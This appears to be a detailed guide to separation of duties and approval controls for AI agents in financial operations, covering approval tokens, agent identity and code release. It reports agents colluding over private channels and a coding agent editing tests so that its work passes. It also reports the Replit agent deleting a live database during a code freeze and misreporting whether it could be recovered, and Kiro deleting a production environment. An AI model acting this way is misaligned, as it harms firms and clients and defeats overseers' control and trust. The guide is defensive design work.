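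The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each piece of work, and the reviewer could send work back until satisfied. They tried dedicated reviewers, agents that reviewed each other, and review by the manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, nor did telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, discover that it was missing patients, and try to fix the problem once they found it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis job, though the link was weaker on the news job. The back-office equivalent is a reviewing agent that approves ten payments of $9,600 because each one matches its paperwork.

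Two changes together worked best. The manager wrote a document specifying what the finished system had to do to be safe, and one agent became the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole result and permission to change any file. A firm can copy the document and the responsibility but should not copy the permission, because an agent that can rewrite any ledger entry to make it safe can also make a false entry alone. A lead that could only reject changes would avoid this, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test one, and the disappointing results with reviewers show that the power to reject is not enough. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, so a team that mixed models might behave differently.

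### Private channels between agents

In the July incident, one agent used a shared message board to give another permission to continue. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this sort of side channel in experiments. It gave teams of agents a common goal, such as dividing up software repairs or hospital transfers, and gave two members a private channel without suggesting that they misuse it. Most of the 19 models tested showed some tendency to collude, judged by the agents' messages and by how much their choices harmed the team.

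Some of this was mild. In one of the researchers' example messages, an agent claims a task and suggests that its partner take a different one. Agents also planned to collude but often did not carry out the plans. A firm that monitored only messages would raise false alarms over such plans, while one that monitored only actions would not detect a plan until it had succeeded.

The requestor and the reviewer in a back office can misuse a channel between them without bad intentions. For example, the requestor could learn from the reviewer's replies which wording gets a payment approved. An attacker may also target the reviewing agent, including one that acts as risk manager in a trading system, so the firm should not assume that the reviewer stays reliable when the requestor has gone wrong.

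### When a reviewing agent adds protection

The reviewing agent should have its own access to source records. For the £48,000 payment to Northfield, it would fetch the invoice from the firm's mailbox and the account history from the bank, and ignore the copies that the payments agent attached. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a survey of research on trading agents, that nobody should sign off a stage of the work based only on the agent's own description of it. The ReguSim result supports part of this, since the requestor's explanation made one model a worse reviewer. The rest of the support comes from Barings, where London could check Leeson's requests only against information Leeson had supplied.

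The two agents should share no memory and communicate only through the request. The request should contain only fixed fields, such as payee, account number, amount and invoice number, so that the requesting agent can't add arguments for approval. COLOSSEUM and the July incident both show that agents use side channels when they have them, but neither provides an estimate of how many bad approvals a firm would avoid by removing those channels.

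Using a different model from a different supplier helps less than the remedy's popularity suggests. The measured correlations fall by between 0.02 and 0.10, which is worthwhile if the second model is as accurate as the first, but the firm may lose more than it gains if the second model is noticeably less accurate. Using two suppliers also reduces the risk that one faulty update affects the requestor and the reviewer at the same time. Ren and colleagues point out that suppliers update the models they host, so the version a firm tested may no longer be the one it is running.

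The argument for a separate owner is based on reasoning alone. Better models would not stop Amira from paying her brother's company if she could still edit both agents' instructions.

The reviewing agent should also be able to refuse a request but not release it. Suppose a person misses 24.2% of bad requests (the volunteers' rate with the best approval screen), the reviewing agent misses 10%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.4. If a bad request has to get past both, 7.6% succeed. If approval from either is enough and the requestor tries both, 26.6% succeed, which is worse than having the person alone, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases. These results are also calculated rather than measured, and the correlation is assumed. But whatever the correlation, adding a second reviewer who can only refuse never lets more bad requests through, provided the first keeps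 checking as before.

The firm still needs the person, even though on those figures the agent alone would miss fewer bad requests than the person alone. The agent's 10% miss rate is for all bad requests, including those that never reach it. If its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the payments agent, it misses 55% of the bad requests that do reach it. A person's errors may overlap less with the payments agent's, and the firm can test that with planted requests as well.

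When a person releases the payment, they should see the reviewing agent's refusals and the reasons for them. The screen should not show that the agent has passed a payment, because a person who sees this may rely on the agent's check instead of doing their own. The gate releases small, routine payments within standing limits without a person seeing them, and the reviewing agent can only hold these payments back.

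## Tying each approval to one exact action

A payment can still go wrong after a reviewing agent and a careful person have both approved it, because its details may change before it leaves the firm. The agent that requested it may also have another way to send money without approval. To address both problems, the central part of the redesign lets the agent propose any action but not carry it out. Only the deployer can do that, and only with an approval token for that exact action.

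Gong and colleagues call this authority–inference separation, because a model's inference that a payment should go out does not authorize the model to send it. They separate the two because "a component cannot reliably police authority it can also bypass". An ordinary login system can establish that an agent may use the payment system, but not that it may send this amount to this payee. Maker-checker, another ordinary control, establishes that two logins took part, but does not guarantee that the firm sends the payment the checker saw.

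### From request to action

The agent starts by submitting a request on a fixed-field form, the same kind that the reviewing agent receives. Each field accepts only one kind of value, and the action comes from a short list, so the gate can apply its rules without interpreting the agent's prose. If the agent attaches an explanation, the firm keeps it only for investigating mistakes later.

The gate checks the firm's own records to confirm that the agent is registered and still active, that its mandate (the firm's statement of what it may do) covers the action, and that the amount is within its limits. It also determines which approvals the action needs. If it cannot establish any one of these facts, it blocks the action. In Gong and colleagues' design, the gate attaches a reason code to every decision, such as one for an expired mandate. An auditor with the same inputs can rerun the decision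 and get the same answer, which is not possible with a model's account of its own reasoning.

If the request satisfies the rules, it goes to the approver, who consents or refuses. Requests within a standing limit skip this step.

The gate then issues the approval token, which contains a hash of the request, an expiry time and a single-use number. The gate signs the token with a secret key so that nobody else can produce a valid one. The hash is a short fingerprint of the request, and changing even one digit of the request changes the hash.

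The request and the token go to the deployer, which makes four checks of its own:

deployer acts only if: signature is genuine AND hash of request received = hash in token AND time now is before expiry AND number is unused

If all four conditions hold, the deployer carries out the action and records the number as used. Otherwise, it refuses. The deployer calculates the hash from the request it is about to carry out and never accepts a hash from the agent.

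The broker tastytrade's confirmation token has most of the same parts, but a customer's agent can get one by itself. In this design, the gate issues a token only when the request meets the firm's rules and, if those rules require it, a person has approved it.

### One changed digit

Suppose the fund manager buys shares through a broker called Calder. The operations agent reads a letter announcing that Calder has a new settlement account, which is where the firm sends payment for its purchases. The agent prepares a request on behalf of Chloe, a settlements clerk. The gate confirms that the agent's mandate covers the request, but every account change also needs a person's approval. Ben phones Calder on the number already on file, reads out the new account number, and approves the request at 10:15. The gate issues a token that lasts ten minutes.

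The last digit of the account number changes from 5 to 8 on the way to the deployer. The cause could be a software fault, an agent that rewrote the request from memory, or a thief. The table shows what the deployer receives. The hashes shown are invented and shortened.

| Field | Approved at 10:15 | At the deployer, 10:19 | Step that refuses a wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | ops-agent-07 | ops-agent-07 | Gate, from the register of agents |
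| Acting for | Chloe | Chloe | Gate, from the record of delegations |
| Action | Change settlement account | Change settlement account | Gate, from the agent's mandate |
| Counterparty | Calder | Calder | Gate, from the list of brokers |
| New account | 40718265 | 40718268 | Ben before approval, the deployer's hash check after it |
| Approver | Ben | Ben | Gate, from the list of eligible approvers |
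| Policy version | 12 | 12 | Gate, then the deployer |
| Hash | 9f3a61 | c20e7b | **Deployer: no match, refused** |
| Expiry | 10:25 | 10:25 | Deployer, from its clock |
| Single-use number | 5518 | 5518, unused | Deployer, from its list of used numbers |

The token is genuine, in date and unused, and every detail except the account number is as Ben approved it. The deployer still rejects the request because the hash it calculates does not match the one in the token. It can do this without determining which account number is right. Calder's old account stays in the records, and the log shows a mismatch for somebody to investigate. In Gong and colleagues' design, only a completed action uses up the one-time number, so the correct request can still go through until 10:25.

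The hash check would also catch a change to the counterparty or the action after approval. If the agent sent the correct request at 10:30, the deployer would refuse it because the token had expired. If the agent sent it twice at 10:20, the deployer would refuse the second copy because the first had used up the number. Repeating an account change does little harm, but repeating a payment would send the money twice.

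### Closing the gaps around the token

The approver's screen and the token must draw on the same record. If the screen reads the account number from one database and the gate hashes a number from another, Ben can approve the right account while the token covers a wrong one. The gate and the deployer must also format the request the same way before hashing it. Otherwise "£48,000" and "48000.00" give different hashes, and the deployer refuses a valid payment.

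When Ben approves a batch of 40 payments, the request may contain only the name of the file that lists them, and somebody could replace the file's contents without changing its name. If a request refers to a file, the token should therefore include a hash of the contents, which the deployer recalculates just before it carries out the request.

The deployer has to mark the number as used and carry out the action in a single step. If it acts first and records the number afterwards, two copies of a request that arrive together can both be accepted. Within one database, the deployer can group the two changes so that both happen or neither does. It cannot do this with a payment, because the money moves through a bank's system. If the deployer records the number, sends the payment and then loses its connection, the firm cannot tell whether the bank received the instruction. Somebody then has to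 check with the bank before the agent requests a new token, or the firm may pay twice.

Circumstances can also change while the request stays the same. Calder might fail at 10:18, or the firm might withdraw the agent's mandate at 10:20, and the hash would still match. The deployer can recheck the facts most likely to change, and the expiry time limits how long an approval can be used after any other fact changes. If the expiry time is very short, though, people have to approve the same request again whenever the deployer is slow. An expiry time also keeps the list of used numbers short, because the deployer refuses expired tokens anyway and can delete their numbers.

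None of this helps if the agent can reach the records by another route. The firm has to remove the operations agent's direct write access to the table of suppliers' bank details, and give only the deployer the service account for the nightly payment file. Any overnight import job that writes to the same table needs a token too. With those routes closed, changing a supplier's bank details would again require two parties. A payment within a standing limit would still require only one party, which is a reason to keep those limits low.

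Staff may themselves look for a way around the gate when it is out of service and a payment is due that afternoon. Gong and colleagues want firms to write a manual procedure in advance, with its own approvers and records, so that nobody improvises one.

### Identifying the agent and the person behind it

The gate can apply its rules only if each request identifies the agent that sent it and the person the agent is acting for. Chloe could save time by giving the agent her own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US government's standards institute, reports that people commonly do this. The log then doesn't show whether Chloe or the agent took an action, which is a particular problem in finance, where a firm may have to prove who authorised a payment.

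NIST also advises giving each agent its own identity and tying its credentials and permissions to the person or system that operates it. Guidance from the US agency CISA and its allies is similar and, according to Enterprise Security Tech, also considers compromised agents that approve payments while appearing legitimate in the audit logs. In Gong and colleagues' design, the register lists each agent's named owner, purpose and permitted kinds of work. The owner is accountable for the agent's mandate for as long as the agent runs, whereas Chloe is responsible for delegating this one task.

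A delegated credential should name both the agent and the person it acts for, such as ops-agent-07 acting for Chloe. If it named only Chloe, the log would wrongly record the agent's actions as hers, as happened when an agent approved a payment in Ben's browser. If it named only the agent, the gate could not stop Chloe from approving a request she had told the agent to make. With both names, the gate can treat Chloe and the agent as one party and require a different approver. The agent should also get no more authority than Chloe has, and a second agent that takes on part of the task should get only the authority that part needs.

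Credentials should also expire quickly. Programs often log in with an API key, which works like a password and may stay valid for years. NIST points out that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and that firms often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the exposed credentials that OpenAI's agents used in the July incident had expired after ten minutes, they would probably have been useless by the time the agents found them.

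An agent may also try to get a person's login by asking for it. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. NIST warns that this feature could be used to collect passwords, and the protocol's guidance is not to use it for sensitive information. A firm that gives every agent its own credentials can tell staff that no agent has a legitimate reason to ask for theirs.

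The agent can use its credential to submit requests all morning, but an approval token lets the deployer carry out only one of them.

### Standards for agent identity

A firm can build much of this from existing or emerging standards. NIST's post discusses several, including these five:

| Standard | What it adds |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE | An identity that a running program can prove cryptographically |
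| OAuth 2.0 | Limited access for a program, without sharing a password |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Detailed permissions, such as one payee and amount, in place of "may make payments" |
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | Proof that the sender holds a private key, so that a stolen token does not work alone |
| Transaction Tokens | A record of what the original user authorised, passed along a chain of programs or agents |

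These standards cover how to identify the parties and describe what they may do, but not who should approve what. A server that follows them will issue permission for a £48,000 payment to an agent acting alone if the firm's rules allow it. The firm has to write the rule that requires a second party.

Official guidance specific to agents is at an early stage. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) listed delegated authority among the complex questions still to be resolved. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, asked the industry how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action, and how to tie an agent's identity to a human's when a person has to approve. The approval token is one possible answer to both questions.

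The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since published a summary of them, and the project page of its cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. The project plans to focus first on agents inside an organisation and address outside agents later. That suits a back office but is less useful to banks whose customers bring their own agents.

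Work on tokens in general is further along. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on keeping access tokens from attackers. According to Jadhav's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026), the guidelines cover how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed AI agents in at least three sessions at its recent San Francisco meeting, including one on tracing delegation. Flanagan (2026) observes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that standards bodies have worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades, and that AI brings back the problems they resolved less well, at greater speed and scale. A firm can protect its own systems without waiting for the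 outcome of these discussions, because it issues all the identities on those systems.

### A test with financial requests

Gong and colleagues tested a prototype of their design on 48 invented cases, 12 each from treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. In 36 cases, something unauthorised would happen unless a control stopped it. Eight were legitimate, and in the other four the firm paid properly for a service that never arrived. They ran every case through three set-ups. In the first, the agent acted directly. The second, which they call a prompt policy, applied common rules in the software that runs the agent but issued no token. The third used the separate gate and the token.

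| Set-up | Unauthorised actions let through, of 36 | Legitimate requests accepted, of 8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent acts directly | 36 | 8 |
| Prompt rules | 20 | 8 |
| Separate gate and token | 0 | 8 |

The prompt rules stopped the 16 cases in which a request exceeded the agent's limits or lacked a valid mandate or approval. Of the 20 cases they let through, 12 involved a request that changed or was repeated after the check. Better rules would not have caught those 12, because the rules ran only once, before the request changed or was repeated.

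The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because no live language model took part, and the researchers wrote the cases, the rules and the gate themselves. A fixed rule that refuses one altered request will refuse all of them, so the researchers expected results of exactly zero or 100%. The results show that the mechanism works on the cases it was designed for, but not how often it would stop a real thief. The tests left out stolen keys, collusion and tampering with the gate. They also provide little evidence about false refusals. Even if the eight legitimate requests had been a random sample, a gate that refuses 31% of legitimate requests would still accept all eight 5% of the time (1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 31%).

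In the four cases where the service never arrived, the first two set-ups marked the job as complete once the payment went out. The third kept it open as an unexplained difference, with a named person responsible for any write-off.

### A harder test with computer commands

Jing's *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports a more demanding test, in which some attacks succeeded. Jing placed a gate, an executor (the deployer) and an auditor between an AI agent and the computer it operates. Jing finalized the benchmark's 313 cases before evaluating any version of the system. They consist of 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to alter or misuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file.

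The main measure is the share of disguised operations that the system permitted, out of the 117 that could actually run.

| Set-up | Permitted, of 117 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| No gate | 115 | 98.3% |
| Basic gate | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full set of checks | 36 | 30.8% |
| Full set of checks and a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The sandbox is part of the operating system and confines the agent to certain folders, regardless of what the gate permits. The gate's rules did not recognise every form a forbidden operation could take, so the gate permitted 27 operations that the sandbox then stopped. A forbidden operation is harder to disguise in a payment request with fixed fields than in a computer command. A firm would still be wise to add a second barrier independent of the gate, such as a payment limit that its bank enforces.

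In calculating the 7.7%, Jing again counted requests for confirmation as permission, so a firm whose staff refused some of those requests could do better. The figure also comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing reran the relevant operations on the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a clear result took effect. That rate, 7.6%, is almost the same, but the model had not predicted that any of those five would take effect. The overall rate is therefore more trustworthy than any list of weak points drawn from the model.

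The benchmark also tested two features of the approval token. In an early version, the approval covered the text of the request but not the file it would run, so the file could change after approval. When the executor rechecked the file's contents just before running it, the system blocked 28 of 31 altered or misused approvals (90.3%), up from 19 (61.3%). Approvals in an early version could also be reused, and the system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to do so. It blocked all such attempts after each approval was limited to a single use.

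Jing found both weaknesses by running the tests after design reviews had missed them. The reusable approval looked like an ordinary success until a test used the same approval twice. Another defect made the gate refuse requests it should have handled, which made the system look safer than it was. A firm should therefore try an altered request and an already used token on a copy of its own payment system, and check whether any money would have moved.

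The full system's protection also blocked 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1% (95% interval 5.2% to 22.2%). The gate blocked none of them. All six were blocked by the sandbox, which let the agent write to fewer places than the gate's rules did. A firm would have the same problem if its gate allowed payments of up to £50,000 and its bank refused anything above £25,000. People would spend time approving payments that then failed, so whoever changes one limit should change the other.

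The gate needs little computing power because it makes no calls to a language model, but it can slow down as the log grows. Finding a newly issued approval took 164 milliseconds in a log of 50,000 lines. Jing then changed the search method and cut this to under one millisecond. The longer delay would hardly matter for a supplier payment, but it could matter for a share order.

All the tests ran on one Windows computer and involved no financial systems, so the overall rates would not apply to a back office. The lessons about rechecking files and single-use approvals probably would apply there, because a payment file that changes after approval creates the same problem as a program that changes after approval.

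### What a valid token cannot prove

Suppose a thief wrote the letter about Calder's new account, and Ben phones the number printed on it instead of the one on file. The thief confirms the account, Ben approves, and the token then protects the thief's account number from alteration. Every later check succeeds. Under this design, every bad request that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved would also have received a valid token. NIST warns that when agents ask for consent too often, people learn to click "allow" without thinking, so requiring a token for more actions could make each approval less reliable.

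The gate also strictly enforces the policy it is given, even a bad one. If the rules set no daily cap per supplier, the gate will issue valid tokens for all ten $9,600 payments in the earlier example. Gong and colleagues point out that a valid but wrong instruction can spread at machine speed before anyone reviews it.

The most serious weakness is an administrator who controls the gate. Anyone who can use the signing key can make a valid token for any request, and anyone who can edit the list of approvers can add a login they control. If Amira had either power, she could bring about any action the gate is supposed to restrict. The redesign increases the possible damage, because a firm that once had separate approval systems for payments, bank details and ledger entries may now have one gate for all of them.

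Gong and colleagues propose dividing control of the gate the same way as control of a payment. Using the signing key should take two people, and changing the rules or withdrawing an agent's mandate should leave the same evidence as a transaction. For a large increase in an agent's limits, a firm could require extra approvers and a waiting period to give others time to object. They acknowledge that such measures prove only that the right keys were used to approve a change, not that the change was sensible.

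Gong and colleagues also consider moving the deployer's checks onto a blockchain, a shared ledger that several organisations can verify. A program there could check the token, make the payment and mark the number as used in one step, and outsiders could confirm that the payment matched the token. But whoever holds the key to upgrade that program may have more power than any manager has under ordinary delegation. The ledger also leaves out much of what an auditor needs. When they examined 1,193 payments on a public blockchain, they could see the payer, recipient and amount, but not whether any institution had authorised the payment. They think a blockchain adds less where one firm controls all the systems, as it does for most of the fund manager's records.

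Adding a second gate to guard the first would only move the problem to whoever controls the second. The firm eventually has to rely on people, but it can at least make sure that no one can change the gate alone. That includes programmers, since anyone who can release new code for the gate without a second person's approval can remove all of its checks.

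## Releasing code and configuration written by agents

The deployer, the ledger and the pricing program need the same protection as the gate because they are also software that somebody could change. Firms have long had different people request, approve and deploy software changes, and auditors check for this separation at companies listed in the United States.

### What auditors test under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

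Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a listed company's managers to assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The Act has no rule about programmers, but auditors developed one because most of the figures in a company's accounts come from software. An auditor who recalculates a management fee in March and finds it correct has learned little about November's fees if somebody could have changed the fee program in between.

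The auditor compares the list of people who can change the code with the list of people who can install it on the live system. Nobody should be on both lists, because developers should not be able to release their own code. The auditor also samples changes from the live system's history, because a change made without a request would not appear in the firm's list of requests. For each sampled change, the auditor asks for a request, a test result, and an approval from someone other than the developer, dated before the release.

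Sampling can easily miss a rare breach. If 2% of changes lacked an approval, a sample of 25 would include at least one only about 40% of the time (1 − 0.98^25). The access check matters more because it covers every change that a developer could have released alone.

### When one agent holds every role

Suppose the fund manager gives a coding agent access to its code and its release tool. Farah, a programmer, asks the agent to rewrite the program that calculates management fees. The agent opens a request, writes the code, writes and runs the tests, and has a second copy of itself review the result. It then merges the change into the main version of the code and installs that version on the live system, finishing the whole job in 12 minutes.

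An auditor who sampled this change would find a request, a test and an approval in the right order, under three different service accounts. But Farah is the only person who took part, and she may not have read the code. To find the problem, the auditor would have to ask who controls the three accounts.

The table compares this with the usual division of work and with a redesign that still lets the agent write the code.

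| Step | Usual practice | One agent with full access | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request the change | Farah | Farah, through the agent | Farah |
| Write the code | Farah | Agent | Agent |
| Set the expected fees for the tests | Accountant | Agent | Accountant, in files the agent cannot edit |
| Approve the change | A colleague | A second copy of the agent | A colleague who did not direct the agent |
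| Build and install it | Release engineer | Agent | Fixed pipeline |

### Tests written by the agent they judge

Suppose a fund's contract sets a fee of 0.75% a year, charged daily on a 365-day year. For a £200 million fund, that is £4,109.59 a day. An agent writing the fee code divides by 360 instead, as lenders often do, and gets £4,166.67. It then writes a test that expects £4,166.67. The code passes because the test repeats the agent's misreading of the contract, and clients overpay by £57.08 a day, or about £20,800 a year.

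The agent could also change a test that somebody else wrote. If an older test expects £4,109.59 and the agent's task is to make every test pass, it can finish the task by editing the expected figure.

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a system from researchers at Amazon for running AI agents that can write new tools for themselves. They warn that an agent improving software against a score can raise the score by changing how the software is judged. Someone other than the agent should therefore control the specification and the evaluation criteria.

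For the fee program, an accountant could work out a dozen expected fees from the contract and store them where the agent cannot edit them. The accountant could also hide a few cases from the agent, in case it writes code that is right only for the examples it has seen. The agent can still add its own tests to catch slips in the code.

### Knight Capital

A release can go wrong during installation even when the code is right. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million this way on 1 August 2012, with no AI involved. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events as found by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

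Knight's order router, SMARS, divided each large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once turned Power Peg on.

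Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that, anyone who turned on Power Peg would have started a stream of orders with nothing to stop it.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

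When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag turned on Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Its eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute the orders continued.

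Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, the technology team tried to fix the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse because Power Peg then started running on those servers too.

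The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the losses. A review of the new code would probably not have helped, because that code worked wherever Knight installed it. The most reliable safeguard would have been a program that compared the software on all eight servers with the approved version and kept SMARS disconnected until all eight matched. A second technician could also have caught the mistake, but might have worked from the same incomplete list of servers. Automatic limits on Knight's total position would have reduced the loss but not prevented the faulty release.

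Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller incident in October 2011, when a trading desk left test data in a live system after a weekend exercise. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that fault without asking more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case (SEC, 2013).

### Coding agents on live systems

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-English instructions. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies after nine days of work. In a post on X that The Stack reproduced, Lemkin complained that this happened "during a code freeze", when the agent was not supposed to change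 anything.

Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually. SaaStr describes the agent's answer as an attempt to conceal what it had done. Fortune's account leaves open whether the agent knew what recovery options existed. In either case, a firm should not rely on an agent to report whether damage it caused can be reversed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced better recovery tools, a planning-only mode for the agent, and an automatic separation between development and live databases. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database, and published applications normally use a different one. Separating the databases is a much stronger safeguard than a code freeze that exists only as an instruction, because the agent in Lemkin's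 case could still write to the live database throughout the freeze.

The second case, at Amazon's cloud business AWS, is more disputed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report from February 2026, based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a customer-facing system. Kiro chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers did not need the second approval that AWS normally requires.

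Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the event affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also called the Financial Times's claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

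The two accounts agree about the permissions and differ mainly over how much to blame the AI. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand, but Kiro's part is still relevant because it reportedly chose the deletion. Asking the engineer for authorisation would not have added a second approver, because the engineer was already directing the agent.

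Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack noted that the company had not specified who counts as a peer.

### Who counts as an independent reviewer

On GitHub, programmers propose changes through pull requests, and the author of a pull request normally cannot approve it. If Farah asks Copilot to write a change, Copilot is the author, and Farah could appear to be an independent reviewer. GitHub therefore does not count her approval. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* states that the rule is meant to ensure an independent review before anyone merges the change.

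The fund manager should apply the same rule to every coding agent, whichever company supplies it. The independent reviewer should not maintain the agent's instructions, because anyone who does can influence the code before reviewing it.

GitHub's newer features make it easier to leave out the second person. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's automatic reviews would fully cover pull requests from its own coding agent. The September setting that lets Copilot's approval count has no stated exception for code that Copilot wrote. A firm that uses the setting should check whether Copilot can approve its own code before relying on the rule about Farah's approval.

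GitHub says administrators can limit Copilot's approvals to chosen files, and that its approval lapses if somebody adds new code afterwards. The fund manager could let Copilot approve changes to help pages and require a colleague's approval for anything that calculates fees or moves money. Shared code would also need a colleague's approval, because a function that rounds numbers may sit outside the fee program's folder and still change every fee.

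### A fixed pipeline instead of the agent

In the redesign, the agent has no login to the live system. After a colleague approves the change, a pipeline (a program that follows the same steps every time) collects the approved version, builds it, runs the accountant's tests and installs it. The agent can propose a new fee program but cannot skip a test or install an unapproved version.

The pipeline needs its own protection because its steps are also written in files, and an agent that could edit those files could delete the step that checks for approval. GitHub advises reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the folder that holds workflows, its name for these automated steps. At the fund manager, a change to the pipeline should need approval from someone outside Farah's team.

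Testing also carries a risk, since running the agent's code gives it access to whatever the test environment can reach. By default, GitHub does not run workflows on Copilot's changes until a person approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) says this slows down testing and introduces a setting to skip the approval. GitHub warns that skipping it may let unreviewed code gain write access or read stored secrets, such as passwords.

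The fund manager could avoid most of this trade-off by testing the agent's code on made-up data, in an environment with no secrets and no connection to live systems. The agent could then run its tests as often as needed, and a person would need to approve the code only when it moved to an environment closer to the real books.

### Matching the released file to the reviewed code

Farah's colleague approves source code, the text that programmers read. The live system usually runs a different file, which a build program produces from that text. The source and the built file have different hashes, so the deployer cannot match them by comparing hashes. Somebody who altered the file during or after the build could install code that no reviewer saw.

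SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard, begun at Google, for closing this gap. Its main tool is provenance, a record of how a build service produced a file. The record lists the build service, the exact version of the source and the hash of the finished file. At SLSA's higher levels, the build service signs the record with a key that the code being built cannot access.

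Before installing the fee program, the pipeline's last step makes four checks:

install only if: provenance signature is genuine AND build service is on the firm's list AND source version = version approved AND hash of file = hash in provenance

The source versions would differ if the agent changed the code after approval, and the hashes would differ if a thief replaced the finished file. Provenance cannot help with the 360-day error, because the colleague approved the wrong formula and the pipeline would build and install it as approved. It also offers little protection if the agent controls the build service, which could then sign a false record.

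L3M further splits the work between two agents. A builder can write and compile code but is not permitted to run it, while a runner can run the code but cannot change it. The parent agent that directs both hands the file to the runner, identifying it by its hash. If an attacker hides an instruction in a document the builder reads, the builder may produce harmful code, but that code won't run unless the parent hands it over. Eisenach and colleagues note that compiling can itself run code, so the builder also needs a closed environment, with no network access once it can read private source code.

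Applying the rule strictly would make a coding agent less useful, because agents find many of their mistakes by running what they write. The fund manager could let its agent run code in the closed test environment and apply L3M's rule to live systems, where only the pipeline may run a new build.

### Staged release and rollback

A staged release exposes a small part of the business to the new version first, and automatic rollback restores the old version if something goes wrong. For the fee program, the pipeline could run both versions overnight on the same data and use only the old version's figures. It would then switch one small fund to the new version, and the other funds later.

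The comparison has to measure something the change could noticeably affect. The 360-day error raises the daily fee by 1.4%, which would stand out in a comparison of fees. But it changes the value of a £200 million fund by less than a millionth per day, so a check on the fund's price would miss it.

Knight also carried out its installation in stages over several days. However, the exchange's programme did not start until 1 August, so those days could not have shown how the servers would handle the programme's orders. To test the release properly, Knight would have had to send test orders with the new flag to each server before the market opened.

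Knight's attempt to remove the new code also shows why a firm should test a rollback in advance. The old version has to work with current settings and data, and Knight's orders carried a flag that had a different function in the old code. When no safe version exists, the pipeline should disconnect the system. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect.

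If a release deletes records, reinstalling the old program does not bring them back, so the firm also needs a separate backup that the agent cannot delete.

### Emergency changes

Some fixes cannot wait for the usual process. If at 7 p.m. the payment program starts sending every payment twice, the firm needs to act within minutes. It should have a procedure ready for this, as it should for an outage of the gate.

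Any staff member on duty should be able to pause the payment program alone, since a pause stops further loss. Installing new code should still require two people, such as the engineer on call and a manager who can approve from home. They can shorten the testing and postpone the paperwork until the next day, when someone who was not involved reviews the change. Any extra access should expire after an hour or two.

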